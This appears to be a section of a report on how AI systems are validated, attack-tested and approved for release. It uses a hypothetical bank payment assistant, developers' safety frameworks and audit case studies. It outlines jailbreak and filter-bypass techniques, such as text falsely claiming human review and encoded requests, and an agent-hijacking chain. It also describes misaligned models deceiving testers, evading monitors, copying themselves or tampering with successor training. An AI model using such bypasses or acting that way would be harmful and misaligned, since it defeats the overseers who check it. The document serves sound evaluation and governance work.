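"Immune to prompt injection" claims more than any finite test can show. A careful statement names the version, the attackers and their budget, and counts scenarios rather than attempts when several attempts share a scenario. It also says how the testers judged success and what they did not test. For an invented browser agent that resisted every attack in 300 scenarios, the result might read:

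> Four testers and an automated attacker tried to make version 2.1 of the agent, with its launch safeguards on, send a user's private data to an outsider. They had up to 50 attempts in each of 300 separate scenarios and could revise their attacks after each failure. No attack succeeded, according to records of the data the agent sent. If new scenarios resemble these, and attackers have the same skill, access and budget, we are 95 per cent confident that attacks would succeed in fewer than 1 per cent of scenarios. We did not test attackers with more attempts or knowledge of the agent's internals. The agent mentioned being tested in 12 scenarios and may have recognised others, so it may behave differently in real use.

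## How validation and attack testing feed the release decision

However carefully test results are worded, someone must still decide whether to release the system. That person needs to know whether the testers attacked the right things, whether their figures are reliable, and what the company did about the weaknesses they found. Attack testers are poorly placed to judge their own work, so validators should judge it. Validators also learn from the attacks which of the developer's claims are false.

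### What each check does for the other

Suppose validators who neither built nor attacked the bank's payment assistant now review the attack test, starting by comparing the bank's claims with the scenario tested. The bank said that the assistant must never send money without the customer's request or reveal account details to anyone else, but the scenario covered only payments, and only a fraudster outside the bank. The 11,500 attempts therefore provide no evidence about leaked account details, dishonest customers or employees. The bank can test those scenarios, or narrow its claims and leave the untested features switched off.

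Next, the validators reproduce a sample of the results. The most reliable attack message worked on three of its five tries, so its true success rate could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. The validators send it 50 more times to the original version and it works 22 times, so the true rate is probably between 30 and 59 per cent. At the observed rate of 44 per cent, the bank's estimate of the possible theft falls from $540,000 to $396,000, which is still critical. The validators also rerun some messages that failed, in case a fault in the setup kept them from reaching the assistant.

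They then confirm that the retest included new attacks designed around the fix, and they write a few of their own.

The validators also learn from the attacks that one of the builders' assumptions was wrong. The builders had expected customer approval for payments above $100 to prevent serious theft, but the attackers took $90 at a time. Other products at the bank may have a similar limit based on the same assumption, and the validators can now look for them. The Frontier Model Forum reports similar lessons from attacks on frontier models. Safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving harmful capabilities accessible, and safeguards that stop a direct request may fail against an indirect one. A developer that assumed otherwise has to revise both its filters and its argument for releasing the model.

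### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Forum describes three possible purposes for outside assessments. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own assessments by replicating tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. In robustness assessments, they test the same safety claims using their own methods, including attacks. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as when a biosecurity specialist helps design a test.

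Confirmation can find mistakes in what the developer did, while robustness work can find attacks the developer never considered. Reviewers who read a safety argument may notice that the developer has underestimated attackers. But the Forum acknowledges that, without hands-on testing, reviewers cannot find new attacks as well as a dedicated attack exercise can.

The Forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for a model far below the threshold for a dangerous capability, with robustness work added for models near or above it. This saves scarce experts' time, but it is partly circular because the developer's own tests determine whether the model is far below the threshold. If those tests failed to bring out the model's full ability, replicating them would produce the same low score. Outsiders could guard against this by briefly trying to get a higher score with their own methods.

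Supplementation provides little independent assurance because a specialist who helps design the developer's test is doing part of the developer's work. If the same specialist later confirms the test, they are reviewing their own work. Developers may use outside experts for more than one purpose at once, so a statement that "outside experts were involved" means little unless it specifies what they did.

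### From finding to sign-off

A finding affects the release decision only if somebody follows it through. For the weakness in the payment assistant, the bank's record might look like this:

| Step | Who acts | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Attack tester | The exact message, system version, number of tries and payment records |
| Severity grade | Tester proposes, validator confirms | Critical: possible theft of about $396,000 in one campaign |
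| Owner | Head of the payments product | A named person and a deadline |
| Fix | Engineers | Software outside the model restricts whom the assistant can pay |
| Retest | Attack testers; validators rerun a sample | No accepted payments from old or new messages; 978 of 1,000 ordinary requests completed |
| Residual risk | Owner describes it, validator checks the description | A fraudster might get onto the register of approved billers; nobody has tested this |
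| Sign-off | Executive who answers for fraud losses | Approval for six months, with a low payment limit for newly registered billers |

The bank should define the grades before the test, because a product team facing a delay has a reason to argue that a "critical" finding is only "high". The owner of each fix has to be a person rather than a department. JPMorgan's reviewers included automating spreadsheets in an action plan, but nobody checked whether it was done.

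The clean retest gives the bank an upper bound of about 0.13 per cent for similar messages, but that figure doesn't cover the billers' register, which the testers never attacked. The record should list the register as an unknown risk, separate from the measured one, because residual risk is easy to understate.

The validators should not be the people who accept the risk, because people who have accepted a risk have a stake in having been right and may be slower to report that it has grown. The executive who signs the approval should be able to refuse, and should answer for the losses if the decision proves wrong. The approval also needs an expiry date, or a risk accepted to meet a launch date will stay accepted indefinitely unless someone reopens the decision.

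For assessments inside AI companies, Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. They also propose that the developer report its progress publicly, so that outsiders can see whether the response to a finding has stalled, even if they cannot read the finding.

### Who can stop a release

At a bank, validators can recommend rejecting a model, but a senior manager or committee usually decides. SR 11-7, the American guidance that applied until April 2026, said that the staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict a model's use. A banking supervisor can intervene later if the bank's practices are unsafe.

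Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create.

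Formal outside review generally comes after the release decision. Anthropic sends its risk report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It hopes to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but does not yet require this. The review is mandatory only if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than with each release, but it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

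Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until it is satisfied, according to OpenAI (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

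OpenAI may since have changed who prepares the evidence. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August and moved its duties to other groups. The advisory group is separate, but its recommendations depend on the quality of the reports it receives.

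Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, the company could make it generally available only after a corporate governance body within Google had found its safety case adequate.

| Organisation | Who prepares the case | Who decides | Who else can stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Developers, with the validators' report | Senior manager or committee | Staff who control model risk, if the bank gives them that authority |
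| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, when comparison with competitors is central |
| OpenAI | Internal teams; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | Company leadership | Board committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Internal teams | Corporate governance body | No outside body |

None of the three AI developers gives an external evaluator a veto. On paper, OpenAI's board committee has clearer power to delay an ordinary release than Anthropic's board or Trust does, though any company's board can normally overrule its executives.

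The developers can also rewrite these rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. The promise therefore doesn't apply in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

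Yet in November, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its shares rose on the news, so investors do not always react badly to caution (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. The episode is evidence that executives can stop voluntarily, but weaker evidence that they would stop because of a bad test result.

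### One team or two

A single team could both validate a system and attack it. Few people are qualified to do either for frontier AI, and those who have attacked a system know best which parts of its documentation are wrong. Splitting the work between two teams can also lose information, for example if a tester leaves a hunch out of the written report.

But a team that does both has to judge whether its own attacks were good enough. If it never thought of hiding instructions in an image, it is unlikely to notice that the scenarios omit images. It would also be reluctant to conclude that its two weeks of attacks were too weak to support a release.

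Using two teams also helps because the overlap between their findings suggests how much both have missed. Suppose an internal team finds 12 weaknesses, an outside team working separately finds 10, and six are on both lists. The outside team found half of the internal team's 12, so if all weaknesses are equally easy to find, its 10 are about half of the total. That implies about 20 weaknesses, of which the teams together found 16, leaving about four. If only two were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 still unfound. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because both teams will tend to find the easier weaknesses.

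Anthropic's goal for its internal red team depends on a similar comparison. It wants the team to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, and it can only know whether it has succeeded if outsiders keep attacking those safeguards.

Validation and attack testing don't need separate organisations. The Forum accepts that internal assessors can provide a fresh view if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessments. A small company could have one group of specialists do both, as long as whoever designs the attacks on a product does not also judge their coverage. Using one team to save resources is hard to justify for a release that could cause catastrophic harm.

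### The safety case

The results of validation and attack testing come together in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already write them. The bank's might claim that the payment assistant is safe enough to offer to personal customers for six months, and support this with four narrower claims:

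- **Outsiders cannot redirect payments.** No attack on the fixed version succeeded, and a code review found that the restriction on payees works as designed.
- **Fraudsters cannot easily join the billers' register.** The bank checks each biller's identity, but nobody has tried to deceive those checks.
- **Customers get accurate answers.** Experts found no serious errors in 300 randomly chosen answers.
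- **The bank tested the version it is launching.** The configuration records match.

Attack testing mainly supports the first claim, and ordinary validation mainly supports the third. Listing the claims together with their evidence shows that the second has the weakest support, which a reader of two separate reports could miss. Validators can then challenge whether the evidence supports each claim, as well as the evidence itself. For example, 300 good answers in English would not support a claim about customers who write in Spanish.

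Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses much the same structure. It sets out eight main claims about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that undetected severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. A third is that even if such misalignment exists, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

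A safety argument that relies on several layers can look stronger than it is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests have missed a dangerous model and a 30 per cent chance that the safeguards would fail. If the two failures are independent, the combined risk is 1.5 per cent. But a model that can deceive its testers may also be able to evade its monitors, and the risk could then be close to 5 per cent. Attack testers can help by looking for a single trick that defeats both the tests and the safeguards.

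The August report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. A model may catch gaps in an argument, but its approval adds almost no evidence that the model can be trusted.

A safety case should change when the evidence changes. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company did not broadly slow development in response. A safety case needs to specify in advance how much risk is too much. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether any finding would have changed the decision.

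### What a check before release misses

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways a safety case can be wrong about the danger a company poses, even when it is right about the system it covers.

Reviewers may examine only the best-behaved product. A developer has many versions of its models at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, copies that run in a customer's own data centre, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A good result for the flagship chatbot is weak evidence about the others. The validator needs an inventory of all these versions, like the model inventory a bank keeps, so that it can choose what to test.

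Staff may also change the configuration after the test without changing the model itself. They might relax a filter, connect a new tool, give the model a memory or send some users' requests to a different model. Sometimes the testers used a trial setup that never matched the real one. Recording the full configuration at the time of the test makes these differences detectable.

Components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the bank has a second assistant that can update billers' details but cannot move money, while the payment assistant can pay only approved billers. Each passes its own tests. A fraudster could trick the second assistant into replacing the electricity company's account number, and the payment assistant would then send the customer's money to the fraudster. The bank would find this weakness only by testing a scenario that includes both assistants. Conversely,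 strong controls around a model with worrying tendencies can keep the risk low.

The last error is to mistake good product security for good company security. A developer may protect its public service with account checks, rate limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its model weights or training systems exposed. This is a realistic concern, as Brundage and colleagues cite thefts of research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An attack test of the chatbot would not reveal this weakness, so at least one scenario should target the weights.

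### Models in use before release

A check before release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes inside the company. Developers use their newest models for research and programming, often well before releasing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. It warns that a misaligned model might run unauthorized copies of itself within the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

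Some models never reach a release decision. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. A rule that required review only before release would not have required anyone to review Model 2.

Anthropic's policy partly closes this gap. Its risk reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The August report also describes a review before internal deployment. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

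In November, Anthropic added an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to improve future models. The wait gives staff time to look for obvious problems, but it is probably too short for a thorough outside evaluation, since Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days just to comment on a report.

It is better to tie reviews to the permissions a model receives than to review every internal version. Developers produce many versions and most are never used for anything important, so reviewing them all would be impractical. A new model could start in a sealed test environment, and need a review before it can change shared code, run large experiments or work without supervision. This would also let useful research begin during the review.

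### Review after release

Brundage and colleagues recommend reviewing faster-changing matters more often. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would run constantly to detect changes in a system's behaviour or configuration.

They also propose that a certificate remain valid only while its assumptions hold. The certificate would name the model version, safeguards and form of deployment, and a significant change to any of them would put its validity in doubt until someone reviewed the change. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation to seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

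The difficulty is deciding which changes are significant, and there is no agreed answer for AI. If every small edit to the assistant's instructions cancelled its approval, the bank's staff would soon wave the reviews through or stop reporting their edits. If only a new model counted, they could connect the assistant to a new payment service without telling anyone. The bank can reduce the problem by listing the triggers at sign-off:

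- a new model version, tool or permission
- a weaker filter or a higher payment limit
- a new kind of input, such as images
- a successful attack on a similar assistant elsewhere

To catch changes that nobody reports, the bank can run its old attack messages against the live configuration every day, using test accounts. This catches only known weaknesses that have returned, so the bank still needs people to invent new attacks at regular intervals.

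The bank also has to decide beforehand what happens when an approval lapses. The assistant could lose its power to send payments automatically and go back to drafting them for customers to approve, until the executive signs again. This is better than taking the assistant offline, which would annoy customers and tempt managers to extend the approval instead.

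## Evidence from AI: did outside testing make systems safer?

Outside testing reduces technical risk only if someone finds a real flaw and reports it to a person who can act, the developer fixes it, someone retests the changed system, and the flaw stays fixed as the system continues to change. A bank can log every finding, name an owner for every fix and put an expiry date on every approval without making its payment assistant any harder to steal from.

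| Link | Evidence that would support it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Testers document a flaw that the developer had missed | They test the wrong product or have too little access |
| Reported | The finding reaches someone who can order a fix | A contract, a redaction or fear of losing work holds it back |
| Fixed | The system itself changes | The developer changes only its documents |
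| Retested | New attacks on the changed version fail | Testers repeat the old attack or run out of time |
| Stays fixed | Tests of later versions still don't find the flaw | An update brings it back |

The chain can be weak even if each link is fairly strong. If each of the five links holds for 80 per cent of the flaws that reach it, only about a third of flaws get through them all. At 90 per cent, the share is 59 per cent. Even a lasting fix may do little good if attackers can switch to another flaw that is just as easy to exploit.

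Most of the evidence from AI concerns the first three links. Studies that count audits or published reports say nothing about the last three.

### Face analysis before and after an audit

The most complete evidence comes from a case that predates chatbots. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess a person's sex from a photograph, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include enough women and enough people with darker skin. Their audit, *Gender Shades*, found that the services made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018.

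Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on all faces, 2017 | Errors on all faces, 2018 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
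| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results, and the biggest improvements were for the group singled out in the audit. This covers the first four links. The retest is especially valuable because outsiders ran it, using photographs they had not given to the companies. They measured a 17 per cent error rate for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. IBM had measured 3.5 per cent in its own replica of the test, but had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence.

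It is less certain that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse start. The researchers also did not pick these two companies at random. They chose Amazon after news that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, so that audit had affected Kairos too. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that it at least sped up the work. It is unknown how long the same fixes would have taken without it.

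The last step in this argument has the weakest support. One retest after 15 months can't show that a flaw stays fixed, and a company could have rebuilt the set of photographs from the published description and tuned its software to them. The repair also did not extend to every use of the technology. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

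Three conditions helped this audit succeed. Anyone could buy access to the services, each photograph had a right answer, and the researchers named several competitors at once, so none wanted to be the last to improve. Testers of frontier models rarely have all three. They often need the developer's permission, experts can disagree about whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, and the details of a successful attack may be too dangerous to publish.

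### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to fix a tool that has a low one. The law addresses the first two links and leaves the third to other laws and to job seekers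 who might avoid a biased employer.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, about 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. This does not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their tool was not covered, because the law applies only if a tool's output outweighs every other criterion, overrules human conclusions or is the sole basis for a decision. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no documents cannot tell which explanation is right.

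Employers also have a reason not to publish audits. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, while a published audit showing bias could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Nearly all the ratios in the audits the students found were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

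In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found more audits but had similar doubts about them. They spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published by early November 2024, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, although the law would not cover all of that software.

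Missing data made many of the results hard to trust. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.84, but the tool also rejects 20 people who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could have fallen below 0.8 in this way. They also noticed that some employers and auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, so anyone who wanted to know whether a tool had become fairer would have needed a saved copy of the earlier audit.

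The city was not checking the audits carefully either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection depended on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

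The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including written procedures for handling complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained a bigger budget, a research and analytics division and a commissioner who became known for his work at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more and better audits, but it would not by itself make the tools fairer, because an employer can comply fully with Local Law 144 and keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 unless another law prohibits it.

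Large measured improvements followed the face-analysis audit, even though it was voluntary and had no legal force. The New York audits were compulsory, but they don't show whether hiring became fairer. The difference is due more to what happened after publication than to legal force. Buolamwini and a new colleague repeated the face-analysis test and named the companies that had improved and those that lagged behind.

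### Flaws that government testers found in frontier models

The best evidence that outside testing led to fixes in frontier models comes from the work of the UK and US government testers, AISI and CAISI. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the two bodies had found and the companies had then fixed.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the model. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. CAISI had studied the product before launch but carried out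 this attack on the released version, so the case supports continued testing after release as much as before it.

In Anthropic's main example, the testers attacked several versions of the filters that screen for help with biological weapons before Anthropic deployed them. They got past early versions with text falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the exchange, and with requests written in code. One attack worked on so many kinds of request that Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's biological safeguards, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to new training for the filters.

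These cases support the first three links well. Competent outsiders found flaws that the developers had missed, and the products changed as a result. The cases also give some support to the fourth link, since the testers attacked successive versions. But the accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to publicise successful repairs and didn't say how many reported flaws remained open. A post about three repairs would read the same whether the developer had fixed 15 of 20 reported flaws or only those three.

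The fourth link can also break, as it did when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could confirm that the final safeguards worked.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to provide progress reports and evaluators to list the recommendations that developers have not yet addressed. METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic is strong evidence for the first link, and a public list of findings and repairs would let readers follow each weakness METR found through the other four.

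### Reviews that changed the evidence

Some outside reviews improve a developer's case for releasing a model but don't change the model itself. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so before the release OpenAI trained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, then measured what they could do. It asked a small group of outside experts, including METR and SecureBio, to review this method.

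The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It adopted nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent, but only two of the other ten. Most accounts of outside testing don't include such a count, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. The changes it described were clearer explanations, new analyses and fuller reporting. They made the evidence for the release more reliable, which can help prevent a bad release, but they did not make gpt-oss itself harder to misuse.

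In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found that some of the reasoning needed strengthening. Readers can have more confidence in the conclusion because METR saw the unredacted text, but strengthening the reasoning does not necessarily change the model.

Reviews like these could reduce risk by leading a company to delay or restrict a release. Showing that a review caused such a change would require a record of what the company planned to do before reading it, which companies don't usually publish.

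### The time it takes to defeat safeguards

In its December 2025 trends report, AISI compared how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak in two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is an attack that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. The experts took about ten minutes to find one for the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for the later model's.

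Luck could explain some of the gap, since a search for a jailbreak may succeed early or late. If the two models were equally hard to attack, and an expert was as likely to succeed in any minute as in any other, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only about one of every 43 comparisons. So the later safeguards were probably harder to defeat, unless AISI picked this pair because the contrast was so large.

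The cause of this trend is still unclear. Developers had other reasons to strengthen their safeguards during those six months, because their models were becoming more capable in biology, their own policies called for stronger protection at that point, and research on filters was advancing. Outside testing probably contributed, given the repairs that Anthropic and OpenAI described, but the trend would look much the same without it. To separate the causes, AISI would need to measure similar safeguards that no outsider had tested.

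A jailbreak that takes more hours to find also isn't proportionally less dangerous. Seven hours is one day's work for one expert, who can then share the method with people who have no expertise. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and protection varied across models and kinds of misuse.

### Governance and incident rates

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to establish that outside testing, or any other governance practice at AI developers, leads to fewer harmful incidents. Such a finding would be the most direct evidence that the practice makes systems safer.

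One obstacle is that careful companies find more of their own incidents. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year and detects eight, while another has 20 and detects four. The public record would show twice as many incidents at the first developer, even though it had half as many. In one real case, Anthropic learned that its models had broken into outside systems only because it searched its old test runs, so a company that never searched would have had a cleaner record.

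Serious incidents are also rare, and there are few frontier developers. If a group of companies averages four serious incidents a year, it will have two or fewer in about one year in four by chance. A fall from four to two after a new audit rule would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked. Models also change so much from year to year that a company's earlier record is a poor guide to what would have happened without the rule.

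### The security-theatre objection

Some critics think red teaming improves a developer's image more than its products. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research and several well-known exercises, and found little agreement about the purpose of red teaming, what testers should attack, or what decisions the results should inform. They accepted that it could be valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

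In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that safety claims about large language models became acceptable because companies performed recognised security routines, even though the tools behind those routines could not deliver the promised safety. When researchers find a flaw, the developer retrains the model, tests it again and announces the result. Repeating this process visibly demonstrates effort but cannot guarantee that the model is safe.

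Spelda and Stritecky's main argument for this comes from software testing. A program with 40 yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, or about a trillion, which is too many to test. Testers have to infer the program's reliability from a sample, using assumptions about where the undetected errors are. A language model accepts far more than a trillion possible inputs. Its safety training can also be undone later. They cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's safeguards and recover its harmful abilities.

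Spelda and Stritecky are right that testing cannot guarantee safety, and a developer that implies otherwise is misleading people. But few safety measures come with a guarantee. Smoke alarms save lives even though they can't guarantee that a house won't burn down. Spelda and Stritecky themselves mention evidence that well-trained filters can make a model harder to jailbreak. Real attacks also stopped working after the repairs to ChatGPT Agent and to Anthropic's filters, which makes those repairs hard to describe as theatre.

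The objection is stronger when testing never changes anything. A developer could commission a red team, publish a favourable summary and release the model on the planned date whatever the result. To outsiders, this may look the same as a serious test. Some of the New York audits came close to this, because a figure was calculated and a summary posted but no one had to respond.

Brundage and colleagues support auditing but share the worry, warning that it could decline into a "checkbox exercise". Their remedies include letting auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, withholding the criteria from companies that might train models to pass, and paying for independent checks on the quality of audits. The New York Comptroller's review suggests how useful such checks could be, since a second look at the same 32 audits revealed how little the first look had caught.

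These remedies would make it harder to pass off empty audits as real ones, but they are still proposals. Until they are adopted, a reader can ask a developer what its outside testers found, what changed as a result and who retested it. If the developer cannot answer any of these questions, there is little reason to believe that its testing reduced the risk.

### What a proper test would measure

Researchers already have a method for settling the causal question, which they have used widely to evaluate social and medical programmes. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) adapts it to AI standards, though nobody has yet applied the approach to standards of any kind. NIST published the report, but an outside economist wrote it, and it does not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

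Lane starts with a theory of change, a written account of how an intervention should lead from resources and activities to outputs, outcomes and final goals. For a standard, the published document is an output, its adoption is an outcome, and trustworthy AI is a goal. The same steps apply to outside testing, where a finished audit is an output, a repaired flaw is an outcome, and less harm is the goal. Counting audits therefore doesn't measure whether flaws were repaired or harm was reduced.

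The next step is to work out the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the testing. Suppose outside testers examine one group of AI products, and the success rate of attacks on them falls from 40 to 20 per cent over a year. If the rate for similar untested products also fell, from 40 to 30 per cent, the testing accounts for only 10 of the 20 points. If attackers became more skilled and the rate for untested products rose from 40 to 45 per cent, the testing accounts for 25 points. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It requires a measurement of both groups before the testing starts, which was missing for Amazon and Kairos.

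Even then, the groups may differ. Companies that volunteer for outside testing may already care more about safety and might have improved faster anyway, which Lane calls self-selection. The most reliable way to avoid this is to choose at random who gets the intervention, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they assigned auditors to factories and later measured the pollution.

Frontier developers are too few to divide into two random groups, but one developer could randomise among its own products. Suppose it has 20 AI agents in use. A separate team attacks all 20 with a fixed budget and records how often it succeeds. The developer then picks ten at random for outside testing this quarter and leaves the other ten until next quarter, unless one has a known danger that cannot wait. At the end of the quarter, the separate team attacks all 20 again with new methods, without knowing which ten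 the outsiders have tested. The difference between the two groups' improvements is an estimate of the effect of the outside testing.

The design would underestimate the effect of outside testing if the outsiders found a flaw in one agent and the developer fixed it in all 20, because the untested group would improve too. Twenty agents may be too few to detect a small effect. A result from one company might not hold at another, particularly one that is slower to fix flaws. The attack success rate is only a stand-in for harm, so the developer would also need to check whether the agents that resisted attacks best in the test had fewer successful attacks in real use.

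Lane recommends starting with a feasibility study and having independent outsiders run the evaluation. Randomised trials can be very expensive, but evaluations that use existing data can cost much less. Developers already keep much of the data this evaluation would need, including test logs, lists of findings and dates of repairs. They would have to start collecting baseline data before the outside testers arrive, because nobody can measure afterwards how vulnerable the agents were.

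## Evidence from other industries

No AI developer is known to have randomly chosen which of its products get outside testing, but researchers have run or found similar experiments in other industries. In Gujarat, factories polluted somewhat less once their auditors became more honest. Studies of workplaces, accounting firms and banks, and two notorious certification failures, help show when an outside check reduces real danger and when it only changes the paperwork.

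### Random safety inspections in California

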